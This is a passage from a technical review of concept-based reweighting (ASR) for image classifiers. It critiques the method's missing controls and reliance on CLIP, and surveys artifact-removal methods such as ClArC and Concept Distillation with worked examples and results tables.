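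On CUB-200-2011, too, Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18 was more accurate than the bottleneck models even before the correction. It scored 76.67% before the correction and 77.31% after it, while the four bottleneck models scored between 58.80% and 74.31% in their original papers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that bottleneck models give up accuracy for transparency, but their claim to outperform existing concept-based methods "by a large margin" depends heavily on these comparisons. The margin is at most one point over methods that also try to improve an ordinary classifier.

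HiBug uses a language model and a vision-language model to find a classifier's weaknesses, then trains the classifier on pictures generated to address them. Huang and colleagues ran it only on the 40 classes, because generating pictures for all of ImageNet would cost too much. It raised accuracy for six networks and lowered it for three, with changes between −0.27 and +0.36 points. ASR did better on all nine, by 0.20 to 0.97 points. But ASR trains on real photographs and HiBug on generated pictures that may look different from the test pictures, so the result could reflect the quality of the pictures as much as the choice of concepts.

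### The missing control

None of these baselines answers the most basic question, which is what would happen if one fine-tuned the same final layer on the same pictures for the same 20 epochs with every weight set to 1. Huang and colleagues do not report such a run. The gain from ASR is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{ASR}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}=\bigl(\text{Acc}_{\text{ASR}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{equal}}\bigr)+\bigl(\text{Acc}_{\text{equal}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}\bigr).$$

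The paper reports only the sum of two effects, one from the concept weights and one from additional training.

There is reason to think the second part matters, especially in the 40-class test. Huang and colleagues made the original model by taking a 1,000-class network and deleting the other 960 classes from its final layer, so the remaining weights were trained for a harder task. The golden retriever weights, for instance, were trained to separate golden retrievers from more than a hundred other dog breeds, only nine of which are left. Any further training on the 40 classes lets the final layer specialise in the easier task, whether or not the training pictures have concept weights. HiBug's mixed results show that further training doesn't always help, but HiBug trains on different pictures.

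The concept weights also differ little between pictures. In the orange-stripes illustration, the most strongly activated picture counts only $e^{0.7592-0.4342}\approx1.38$ times as much as the least activated one. If half the pictures of a class had a value of 0.74 and the other half 0.44, their weights would be 1.15 and 0.85. Fine-tuning with these weights is similar to fine-tuning with equal weights, so it would be a little surprising if the weights produced the whole gain, though they may produce part of it.

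A second control would randomly shuffle the weights among the pictures within each class. This would keep the spread of the weights but break their link to the concept. Both controls would be easy to run because only the final layer needs training and Huang and colleagues have published their code.

### From higher accuracy to weaker shortcuts

Huang and colleagues say their correction reduces spurious correlation, which they define as "incorrect dependence of a class on unrelated concepts". On this view, the accuracy gains are a sign that the classifiers depend less on such concepts. This is plausible, since a classifier that stops relying on a shortcut should make fewer mistakes on pictures where the shortcut leads to the wrong class.

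But even if the concept weights are responsible for these gains, they could raise accuracy without affecting any shortcut. A tabby cat mislabelled as a tiger cat probably matches the tiger cat description poorly, so it gets a lower weight, which reduces the influence of the wrong label. The template descriptions may also help the classifier tell similar animals apart.

Ordinary test pictures tend to contain the same shortcuts as the training pictures, so a classifier can gain accuracy on them by relying more on a shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that average accuracy on such a test overestimates how well a model will do elsewhere.

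An invented example with the group sizes of the Waterbirds training set shows how this can happen. Suppose a test set has the same mix of groups, and fine-tuning makes the classifier rely more on the background:

| Group | Share of pictures | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 98% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 75% | 70% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 60% | 50% |
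| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 94% | 96% |
| Average | | 95.8% | 96.7% |

The average rises by about 0.9 points, as much as the largest gain in the 40-class test, while worst-group accuracy falls by 10 points. Suppose instead that a repair raises the accuracy for waterbirds on land from 60% to 80% and leaves the other groups unchanged. This large improvement adds only 0.23 points to the average, about the same as the gain for VGG-19. A change of a few tenths of a point in average accuracy is therefore compatible with a shortcut that is much weaker, stronger, or unchanged.

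Distinguishing between these cases requires accuracy for each group, or accuracy on test pictures in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class. Huang and colleagues report neither. Waterbirds was a suitable and readily available test, because its birds come from CUB-200-2011. In other work on concept vectors, *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues (2025) test for shortcuts directly by evaluating corrections on models that rely on artifacts in the data, including in medical images.

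The paper also doesn't report a simpler measurement, the cosine between concept vector and class gradient before and after the correction, though Huang and colleagues use this cosine to compare different kinds of concept vector. The change in cosine would show whether the correction ties classes more closely to their concepts. It wouldn't show whether a shortcut had become weaker, since a class can come to depend more on both its concepts and the shortcut.

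The only remaining evidence about which parts of an image the corrected models use is the relevance maps for nine photographs. This evidence is limited because the photographs were selected and because some of the mistakes are ambiguous. Two photographs show eggnog that the model had labelled "soup bowl". If the eggnog was in a bowl, the model may have correctly identified the bowl, while the official label names the eggnog.

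Unlike direct alignment or a bottleneck model, the correction does not reduce average accuracy on these datasets. Someone with other reasons to expect ASR to weaken a particular shortcut can try it without expecting average accuracy to fall.

### No independent replication

All of these results come from the team that developed the method. No independent group appears to have published a replication of the correction in 2025 or 2026. Delzer and Bender did not test ASR, but they re-tested five other methods for removing shortcuts, including last-layer retraining on balanced data and two methods that use a concept vector for the shortcut.

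Replication would be especially valuable for gains this small. Delzer and Bender note that papers introducing a repair typically compare it with a limited set of baselines, and that the improvements often depend on the experimental setup. Some independent benchmarks have found that ordinary training matches or beats the leading repairs. A replication of ASR that included equal weights as a baseline and reported accuracy for each group would address both main gaps in the evidence.

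## When weighting images by a concept weakens a shortcut

The strength of a spurious correlation depends on how many training images of a class contain the shortcut, and ASR changes how much each image counts. We can therefore use the weighting formula to calculate how far the weights can shift the correlation, and in which direction. We can't tell from average accuracy whether ASR weakens a shortcut.

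### How far the weights can shift the correlation

The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water. With equal weights, the birds on land have 56/1,113 = 5.0% of the total weight of their class. ASR weights each image in proportion to $\exp(a_C(x))$, so the new share depends only on the average of this exponential in each group. Let $r$ be the ratio of the two averages:

$$r=\frac{\text{mean of }\exp(a_C(x))\text{ over waterbirds on land}}{\text{mean of }\exp(a_C(x))\text{ over waterbirds on water}} .$$

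The waterbirds on land then have a share of

$$\frac{56\,r}{56\,r+1057}.$$

| Ratio $r$ | Share of waterbirds on land | |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{-0.3}\approx0.74$ | 3.8% | the spurious correlation gets stronger |
| 1 | 5.0% | no change |
| $e^{0.3}\approx1.35$ | 6.7% | the spurious correlation gets weaker |
| $e^{\sqrt2}\approx4.11$ | 17.9% | upper limit for a ResNet |
| $e^{2}\approx7.39$ | 28.1% | upper limit for any network |
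| 18.9 | 50.0% | equal groups, out of reach |

Even a ratio of $e^{0.3}$ is a high estimate. In Huang and colleagues' orange-stripes illustration, the highest and lowest activation values differ by 0.325. To produce this ratio with such a range, nearly every waterbird on land would have to be at the top and nearly every waterbird on water at the bottom.

The upper limits follow from the use of cosines. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so its exponential lies between $e^{-1}$ and $e$, and $r$ cannot exceed $e^2$. For a ResNet the limit is lower because its final features are averages of non-negative numbers, so no two feature vectors are more than 90 degrees apart. If $f_1$, $f_2$ and the concept vector $v$ all have length 1, then

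$$v\cdot f_1-v\cdot f_2\;\le\;\lVert f_1-f_2\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\,f_1\cdot f_2}\;\le\;\sqrt2 .$$

An odds ratio measures the correlation across both classes. The odds of a water background are 1,057 to 56 for waterbirds and 184 to 3,498 for landbirds, which gives an odds ratio of 359. Without a spurious correlation it would be 1. ASR divides the odds ratio by $r$ and by the corresponding ratio for landbirds, which compares those on water with those on land. If both ratios are $e^{0.3}$, the odds ratio falls to 197, and if both reach the absolute limit of $e^2$, it falls to 6.6. ASR can therefore weaken the correlation in Waterbirds but cannot remove it. In a less skewed dataset, it could in principle balance a class if at least 12% of its images lacked the shortcut.

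These shares somewhat understate the effect on the final layer, because an image's pull on the class weights also depends on how far the model's prediction is from the right answer. Suppose the remaining error averages 0.5 for waterbirds on land and 0.05 for those on water. The birds on land then account for 35% of the total pull when all images are weighted equally, and 42% when $r=e^{0.3}$. This increase is larger in percentage points than the one from 5.0% to 6.7%, though both multiply the odds by 1.35.

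The limit also depends on how sharply ASR's weights increase with activation. If ASR used $\exp(a_C(x)/0.1)$ instead of $\exp(a_C(x))$, a difference of 0.3 in activation would give $r=e^3\approx20$, and the two groups would have almost equal weight. But a difference of −0.3 would reduce the share of waterbirds on land from 5.0% to 0.3%. The sign of the difference therefore matters more than the sharpness of the weights, because sharper weights strengthen the correction when $r$ is above 1 and worsen the imbalance when it is below 1.

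### What determines the direction

In the earlier example with two features, body and background, a waterbird on water has the feature vector (2, 1) and a waterbird on land has (2, −1).

Suppose first that the concept vector is perfect, the kind the method is meant to find, and points along (1, 0), the bird's body alone. Both birds have an activation value of $2/\sqrt5\approx0.89$, so $r$ is 1 and the correlation stays as strong as before. The correction could still help, because within each group it gives more weight to the images that show the bird most clearly. If the model then relies more on the bird's body, that can outweigh the background. The model would still use the shortcut, but it would make fewer mistakes because of it.

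The correlation weakens if the concept is easier to see when the shortcut is absent. For example, a duck's webbed feet are easier to see on a lawn than when it is swimming, so in ordinary photographs a good concept vector for webbed feet might give ducks on land more weight. This is unlikely to happen in Waterbirds, because a swimming duck's feet are missing from its cut-out, whichever background it is pasted onto.

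If the concept vector also contains the shortcut, the correction strengthens the correlation between class and background that it was meant to weaken. With a vector along (2, 1), which is part bird and part water, the waterbird on water has an activation value of 1 and the one on land has 0.6. The ratio is $e^{-0.4}\approx0.67$, and the share of waterbirds on land falls to 3.4%.

Anyone with group labels for a few hundred training images could estimate $r$ before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues don't report $r$ for any class. Needing labels partly undercuts one attraction of ASR, which is that nobody has to identify the shortcut, and someone who has the labels could also retrain the final layer on balanced groups. But without a check like this, the user doesn't know which of the three cases applies.

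### Weights lose influence in long training

Even a favourable ratio may have little effect if training continues for long enough. Suppose the final layer can classify every training image correctly. Let $m$ be an image's margin, the logit of the right class minus the highest other logit. Once $m$ is large, the cross-entropy loss is roughly $e^{-m}$ if one other class is the main competitor. ASR multiplies this by a weight proportional to $e^{a}$, where $a$ is the activation value, so the weighted loss is proportional to

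$$e^{a}\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-a)} .$$

The weighting therefore has the same effect as reducing each image's margin by its activation value. Suppose one image has a margin of 2 and an activation of 0.4, and another has a margin of 3 and an activation of 0.7. The weights noticeably lower the ratio of the first image's loss to the second's, from 2.7 to 2.0. But the model can always reduce the loss further by scaling up its final-layer weights. When they have grown tenfold, the margins are 20 and 30, and the ratio is about 22,000 without the image weights and 16,000 with them, so the image closer to the boundary dominates the loss either way.

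Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether real networks behave like this. They started from a proof by Soudry and colleagues that a linear classifier trained on separable data approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on where the data points lie. They trained a small image network to tell cats from dogs for 1,000 epochs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights clearly changed the predictions early in training, but by the end the results for most ratios looked like those of unweighted training. Models with different weights agreed on 82% of the test pictures on average, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The comparison is uneven because the first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some noise, but it gives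 little sign that the weights still mattered.

A penalty on large final weights restored some of the effect, as the explanation predicts, because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that every demonstration of this failure in neural networks used a loss with an exponential tail. Cross-entropy is such a loss, so the limitation applies to ASR, but it need not apply to every form of weighted training. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarises related work by Xu and colleagues, who found that weighting examples leaves the final model unchanged under common losses but can speed up training on imbalanced data.

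Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why re-weighting helps early in training. They trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could separate the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. When the rare digits counted ten times as much, all four improved together, and the network had learned them by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weights change the order in which the network learns features but not where it ends up. This applies only loosely to ASR, because their network learns its own features while ASR freezes the backbone, and ASR's weights differ by much less than a factor of ten.

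Huang and colleagues train for only 20 epochs, and whether that is short enough depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18's final linear layer uses 512 features per image to sort about 1.3 million training images into 1,000 classes. It almost certainly cannot classify them all correctly, so the image weights can continue to influence which ones it gets wrong. *Thumb on the Scale* studies weighted last-layer retraining in a similar setting, where the final layer is too simple to fit all the data.

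On Waterbirds, by contrast, Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified every training image correctly, so in a long run the weights would gradually lose their influence. Twenty epochs are probably too few for that, but may also be too few to change the classifier much. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, "early" means soon after a random start, when the errors are large. ASR starts from a finished classifier, whose errors on its own training images may be close to zero, which would make the gradients small from the beginning. With the same batch size, 20 epochs also contain about 270 times fewer update steps on Waterbirds than on ImageNet.

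### What concept vectors contain besides the concept

Nobody appears to have published $r$ for an ASR correction. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether concept vectors represent the concepts they are named after.

One of the two measures Huang and colleagues use, concept accuracy, rose from 68.9% to 77.5% on the ResNet-18, where guessing would give 50%. The test covers 468 visual concepts from Broden, a collection of pictures with labelled objects, parts and textures. Huang and colleagues chose positive examples in which the concept was the only one labelled, which removes some of the things that usually appear with it. But the counterexamples were random pictures of other concepts, so a vector could still score well by detecting an unlabelled setting in which the concept typically appears.

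The other measure, concept-to-class accuracy, is an average cosine despite its name. A language model finds pairs of concepts and classes with similar names. For each pair, Huang and colleagues compute the cosine between the concept vector and the gradient of the class logit. The average rose from 6.2 to 24.6 on the ResNet-18, apparently on a scale where 100 would be perfect alignment. These are cosines of about 0.06 and 0.25, or angles of 86 and 76 degrees. The improvement is large, but even the better vectors point in a rather different direction from the class gradients.

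A higher concept-to-class accuracy is also not always better. If the model relies on a shortcut, a concept vector that contains the shortcut aligns more closely with the class. In the example with two features, the biased model has weights (1, 3). Their cosine with the pure bird vector (1, 0) is 0.32, but with the contaminated vector (2, 1) it is 0.71. A high value therefore doesn't show whether the vector captures the right concept or whatever the model uses to predict the class.

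Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke test for contamination more directly in *Probing the Probes*. They trained an ordinary concept vector for "horse" on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected pictures without horses that this vector wrongly classified as containing one, and trained a second vector with these false positives in place of the horse pictures. They did the same for 148 kinds of object in a ResNet-50. The ordinary vectors had an average accuracy of 81%, and the second vectors, trained without any examples of the concept, reached 74%. The average cosine similarity between the second vectors and the ordinary ones was 0.62, higher than between vectors for different concepts that occur in the same places.

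Part of the 0.62 comes from the procedure itself, because the first vector selects the training pictures for the second. But this can't easily explain the 74%. If the first vector's mistakes were random, a vector trained on them would find real horses no better than guessing. Both vectors must respond to something that usually accompanies horses or looks like them. This could be the background, but it could also be a feature such as legs, which are reasonable evidence for a horse and could cause the first vector to misclassify a cow.

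A second experiment in the same paper tested the effect of the background by keeping the object and replacing everything around it with a random picture. The accuracy of ordinary concept vectors fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, only a little better than guessing. Some of this fall may have occurred because the artificial pictures disturbed the network's features in other ways. Even so, the fall is hard to explain if these vectors mostly capture the object.

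These experiments used ordinary concept vectors from a slightly earlier layer, so language-guided vectors might do better. But the probe images for language-guided vectors are the best and worst matches for a description in the classifier's own dataset, which gives some reason for concern. In Waterbirds, for example, most of the best matches for "a bird with webbed feet" would be waterbirds, and about 95% of these would be on water even if CLIP ignored the background. Most of the worst matches would be landbirds on land. Water would then help to predict CLIP's values across the probe images, so the concept vector would probably partly encode water. On a dataset with a strong shortcut, $r$ below 1 therefore seems more likely than $r$ above 1. Taking probe images from a collection without the correlation would reduce this risk.

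### Errors that come from CLIP

The argument so far assumes that CLIP scores the described concept correctly. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this for concepts that are parts of an object, such as a bird's tail. They compared pictures of a class with the part visible, pictures of the same class with the part not visible, and pictures of another class that doesn't have the part. The table shows CLIP's average similarity score (on a scale of 100) for the part's name. The failure rate is how often a set of pictures without the part scored higher than a set with it.

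| Dataset | Same class, part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |
| Monuments (MonumAI) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |

CLIP's scores depend mostly on which class is in the picture and hardly at all on whether the part is visible. Kazmierczak and colleagues call this concept hallucination. They note that the test may exaggerate the problem because the pictures without the part include more close-ups, which tend to score higher.

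ASR only compares images of the same class, so telling one class from another doesn't help it, although this is useful in most other applications of concepts. ASR has to rank waterbirds by how clearly they show webbed feet, and CLIP does little better than chance at this. If CLIP's scores contain hardly any information about the concept within a class, other differences between the images, such as their backgrounds, have more influence on the ranking.

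CLIP also has a reputation for handling negation poorly, which matters for the template descriptions. Suppose "not" has no effect, and the text vector for "tiger cat, not tabby cat" is the average of the vectors for the two names. A photograph that scores 0.28 for "tiger cat" and 0.27 for "tabby cat" would get 0.275. A photograph of a more typical tiger cat, scoring 0.29 and 0.21, would get only 0.25. ASR would then give more weight to the tiger cats that look most like tabbies, the opposite of the description's purpose.

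If CLIP ignores "not", however, a shortcut could become less of a problem. If CLIP associates one bird species with water and a similar one with forest, a vector for both names contains both habitats, which partly cancel out. A vector for the difference between the species would include the difference in habitat. Subtracting CLIP's vector for one class name from its vector for the other would avoid the uncertainty about "not", but it would make the difference in habitat explicit.

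Replacing CLIP with a newer model might not help. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. For each object, they asked GPT-4 what usually appears alongside it, used an object detector to find pictures with and without these companions, and asked the models whether the object was there. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when a companion was present and 67.6% of the time when it was absent. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, the figures were 96.9% and 86.4%. The companions also led the models to report objects that weren't there. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 6.8% of pictures with the companion and 0.3% without it.

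These gaps are somewhat inflated because Hosseini and colleagues report the largest gap for each object, out of as many as 32 candidate companions. All five models in the study are also fairly small, and larger ones may do better. But simple classifiers trained on the image features alone, without the language model, still had an average gap of about six percentage points, so the problem arises at least partly in the features. Telling the models which companion to disregard did not remove the gap. If CLIP's image features have the same problem, a better-worded description would not be enough to keep shortcuts out of the concept vector.

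### Cleaner vectors and better-localised concepts

Researchers have proposed several ways to make concepts more precise, though nobody appears to have tested them with ASR. Kazmierczak and colleagues try to correct CLIP's scores directly with a method called CHILI. It splits each score into contributions from different image regions and different attention heads, the components of CLIP's image encoder that combine information between regions. It then gives more weight to the heads that tend to respond where the concept is, which requires some images with the concept outlined.

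CHILI helps modestly. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured how often a picture with the part scores higher than a picture of the same class without it, where guessing would give 0.5. CHILI raised this from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on the bird pictures. When they built concept bottleneck models from the corrected scores, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.55% to 72.80%, so someone who judged concepts only by accuracy would prefer the contaminated ones. They suggest, plausibly, that context had helped the original model classify pictures.

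Other methods change how the concept vector is trained. *Probing the Probes* includes vectors trained to respond only inside the outline of the object, and vectors that treat every position in the picture alike. A combination of the two had the highest accuracy on pictures with random backgrounds, 60.7% compared with 55.1% for ordinary vectors, but scored only 72.8% on normal pictures, compared with 82.9%. Pahde and colleagues instead take the difference between the average features of pictures with and without the concept. The resulting vectors are robust to noise but reached only 53.5% on random backgrounds. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke suggest that these vectors may be useful for removing a shortcut, because they capture everything correlated with it. For the same reason, they seem a poor choice for a concept that ASR is supposed to strengthen.

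A different teacher could improve the language-guided vectors. Huang and colleagues found that EVA-CLIP, a later variant of CLIP, raised concept accuracy on the ResNet-18 from 77.5% to 79.9%. They also found that versions of CLIP that split images into larger patches produced slightly better vectors, and they suggest this is because these versions focus more on the overall concept than on local details. If so, higher concept accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better localisation.

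The most direct remedy is to remove the contamination afterwards. *Probing the Probes* does this by subtracting from the ordinary vector the part that it shares with the vector trained on false positives:

$$v_{\text{cured}}=v-(v\cdot v_{\text{fp}})\,v_{\text{fp}},$$

where both $v$ and $v_{\text{fp}}$ have length 1. For the concept "car", synthetic images that strongly activate the ordinary vector contain roads and vegetation, and these are much less prominent for the cured one. The evidence is visual so far, and the subtraction could also remove real features of the concept if the false positives resemble it.

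In the example with two features, the subtraction works perfectly if the false positives differ from other pictures only in the background. It turns the contaminated vector (2, 1) into (2, 0), which raises $r$ from 0.67 to 1 and the share of waterbirds on land from 3.4% back to 5.0%. The correction then no longer strengthens the shortcut, but to weaken it, the vector would have to point away from the water. Subtracting twice as much would give (2, −1), an $r$ of 1.49 and a share of 7.3%. This could work without anyone naming the shortcut, since the false positives come from the vector's own mistakes, but the vector would no longer represent only the bird's body.

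## Experiments with planted and known artifacts

Researchers often create a shortcut themselves to test what a correction actually does to it, since calculations with group sizes and weights show only what the correction could do. They add an artifact, such as a timestamp, to many training pictures of one class, train a classifier and then correct it. Because they control the artifact, they can test the classifier on the same pictures with and without it.

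### How the tests measure reliance

In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) put a timestamp on half of the ImageNet training pictures of tench, a kind of fish. A VGG-16 fine-tuned on this data classified 68.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to 43.5% when every test picture had the timestamp. The pictures were otherwise unchanged, so the timestamp accounts for the 25-point drop.

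This test measures reliance on the shortcut more directly than an ordinary accuracy test, where a half-point gain could accompany either weaker or stronger reliance. Here, a correction that weakens the shortcut should raise the 43.5%, and any fall in the 68.7% is a drawback of the correction.

A model's reliance on an artifact lowers its accuracy when the artifact appears on test pictures of every class, but raises it when the artifact appears only on the class it accompanied in training. The increase can be small even for a strong shortcut, because the model may already recognise most pictures of that class without the artifact.

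Planted artifacts can also be unrealistically strong. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes shortcuts from backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a pattern to pictures of other classes and relabeling them as the target class. Only the pattern fits the new label, so the model learns to let it override everything else in the picture. A shortcut usually appears next to valid evidence and has a weaker effect.

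In the timestamp test, Dreyer and colleagues also put the timestamp on 0.1% of the pictures from all classes and relabelled them as tenches, to make the networks more sensitive to it. With about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, mislabelled pictures with a timestamp would outnumber real tenches with one by roughly two to one. A natural shortcut of this kind would probably cause a smaller drop.

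Other experiments use artifacts that were already in the data. A common choice is ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs for training cancer detectors. Some photographs of benign lesions have coloured patches beside the lesion, so a classifier can learn that a patch means "benign". Researchers can't vary how often patches occurred when the photographs were taken, but they can cover the patches and check whether the prediction changes.

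### Concept Distillation

Concept Distillation is the direct alignment method that lowered accuracy when Huang and colleagues tried it on ImageNet. They used it to strengthen right concepts. Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, had tested it on classifiers for the opposite purpose, to make them less sensitive to a misleading concept. Their concept loss is

$$L_C(x)=\bigl|\cos\bigl(\nabla L(f(x)),\,v_C\bigr)\bigr| ,$$

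where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the features. When the two vectors are perpendicular, $L_C$ is zero and a small step along the concept leaves the classification loss unchanged. The absolute value prevents training from going too far and creating the opposite bias. Gupta and colleagues fine-tune the model on $L+\lambda L_C$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Replacing $L_C$ with $1-L_C$ would raise the sensitivity instead.

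They apply this loss to the last convolutional layer, which comes before the final classification layer. To define a loss at that point, they cluster the features of each class and use the cluster centres $P_1,\dots,P_K$ as prototypes. The average squared distance from an image's features to the prototypes of its class,

$$L_p(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert f(x)-P_k\rVert^2 ,$$

then takes the place of $L$ inside the cosine.

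A biased classifier is a poor source of concept vectors. If every zero in the training data is red, the classifier's features may mix redness with the shape of a zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore use DINO, a large network trained on many unlabeled images, as a teacher. A small autoencoder maps DINO's features into the classifier's feature space, and they train the concept vector on the mapped features. This needs only 50 to 150 example pictures. DINO plays a similar role to CLIP in LG-CAV, but the concept is defined by pictures instead of a description.

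The experiments tested Concept Distillation on three sets of handwritten digits with planted shortcuts. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour during training, and the test inverts the colours. In TextureMNIST, each digit has its own texture during training, and the test uses random textures. In DecoyMNIST, a grey patch at the edge of the picture indicates the digit. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The rival methods penalise a model for using pixels that a rule marks as irrelevant, and the last column shows results for Concept Distillation combined with such a pixel-level loss.

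| Dataset | Uncorrected | Best rival | No teacher | With teacher | With teacher and pixel-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.1 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 41.8 | 50.9 |
| TextureMNIST | 11.2 | 11.4 | 38.7 | 48.8 | 56.6 |
| DecoyMNIST | 52.8 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 99.0 |

The patch in DecoyMNIST doesn't touch the digit, so the rival methods can mark its location as irrelevant. Colour and texture cover the digit, so a concept vector works better there than a pixel rule. But the corrected models still misclassified almost half of those digits. The 99% accuracy on DecoyMNIST shows how accurately a network can classify such digits when it doesn't rely on a spurious cue.

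The improvement was smaller on BFFHQ, a dataset of faces where the label is gender and the shortcut is age. The training pictures show young women and old men, and the test pictures show old women and young men. Accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.0%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The results depend heavily on the teacher. Gupta and colleagues replaced DINO with small networks trained on coloured digits. When 5% of the teacher's training data had the colour bias, the corrected classifier reached 40.5% on ColorMNIST. When 90% had it, the classifier reached only 23.2%, less than with no teacher. A teacher trained on grey digits gave a similar result (23.6%), because its training data contained no colour. A teacher therefore has to encode the concept and separate it from the class, which CLIP also has difficulty doing for the parts of a bird.

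These experiments also show how misleading a TCAV score can be. The uncorrected ColorMNIST model had a score of 0.52 for colour, close to the 0.5 that Dreyer and colleagues interpret as no consistent influence. Yet inverting the colours reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero.

### Removing the artifact's direction

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), proposed by Anders and colleagues, starts from a concept vector for the artifact itself. Someone first labels which pictures contain the artifact. Delzer and Bender explain that the labeled pictures should all come from one class, because otherwise the vector would also encode the difference between classes.

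If $v$ is the artifact vector, scaled to length 1, and $a$ holds an image's features in the chosen layer, the correction replaces $a$ with

$$a'=a-\bigl(v\cdot(a-z)\bigr)\,v .$$

This gives every image the same amount of the artifact as the reference point $z$ and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. In projective ClArC (P-ClArC), $z$ is the average of images without the artifact, and the correction runs whenever the model makes a prediction. In augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC), $z$ is the average of images with the artifact, and the model is fine-tuned on the altered features so that it learns to ignore the artifact.

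Suppose we treat water as the artifact in the waterbird example with weights (1, 3). P-ClArC then sets the background feature to −1, its value for land, in every picture. Landbirds get a logit of −5, but waterbirds get 2 − 3 = −1, so the model now misclassifies all waterbirds. As Delzer and Bender note, whether P-ClArC needs fine-tuning depends on how the artifact is distributed. It works without fine-tuning if the model already classifies pictures without the artifact correctly, as with a timestamp that only ever appeared on one class. The waterbird model doesn't meet this condition, because it also uses a land background as a shortcut.

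A-ClArC sets the background feature to +1 everywhere and fine-tunes. The weight on water and the constant $b$ then have the same effect on the logit, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount. It can cancel the unwanted 3 by lowering the weight from 3 to 1.5 and the constant from 0 to −1.5. On real pictures, where the background varies again, half of the original weight on water remains. This fits Dreyer and colleagues' objection that A-ClArC may only partly unlearn a shortcut because it acts on the model's sensitivity indirectly.

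Their own version, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), penalises the sensitivity itself. It adds the square of the quantity behind the TCAV test to the classification loss:

$$L_{RR}(x)=\bigl(\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v\bigr)^2 .$$

In the final linear layer, the penalty is $(w_k\cdot v)^2$, which is 3² = 9 in the example. Its gradient points along $v$, so the penalty lowers the weight on water without changing the weight on the bird. To correct all classes at once, Dreyer and colleagues give each logit a random plus or minus sign and add them up before taking the gradient. Averaged over the signs, the penalty equals the sum of the squared sensitivities, so the sensitivities of different classes can't cancel out.

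They tested these methods on the timestamp and two less visible artifacts. In hand X-rays used to estimate a child's age, they brightened pictures of one class. In ISIC, they hid a message, barely visible to people, in the last bits of the pixel values. The table shows the VGG-16's accuracy in per cent on clean test pictures and on test pictures that all contain the artifact.

| Method | X-rays: clean / artifact | ISIC: clean / artifact | ImageNet: clean / artifact |
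|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 |
| Pixel-based penalty | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 |
| A-ClArC | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 |

The uncorrected model went through the same ten epochs of fine-tuning, so extra training can't explain the difference. The ASR experiments lack this control. The pixel-based penalty didn't help with brightness because brightness has no location to mark.

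RR-ClArC had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on pictures with artifacts for all three network types and all four datasets in the study, including the CelebA faces. Its accuracy on clean pictures usually changed little, but at worst it fell by 5.5 points.

The researchers added each artifact to clean pictures and measured the cosine similarity between the average change in the VGG-16's features and the concept vector. The similarity was above 0.9 when the concept vector was the difference between the average features of pictures with and without the artifact, but below 0.6 when the vector came from an ordinary linear classifier. This supports the suggestion in *Probing the Probes* that vectors based on average differences are useful for removing a shortcut.

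RR-ClArC can also apply the penalty to a single class. This is useful when the artifact is a timestamp, because the model needs similar features to recognise a digital clock. A-ClArC and P-ClArC lowered accuracy on classes like this, but RR-ClArC did not when applied only to the tench class.

### Damage to clean pictures

As with the digital clock, removing a direction from every picture also removes any useful features that overlap with it. In one severe case from Dreyer and colleagues' own results, P-ClArC reduced the accuracy of an EfficientNet, another convolutional network, from 84.2% to 19.7% on clean ISIC pictures.

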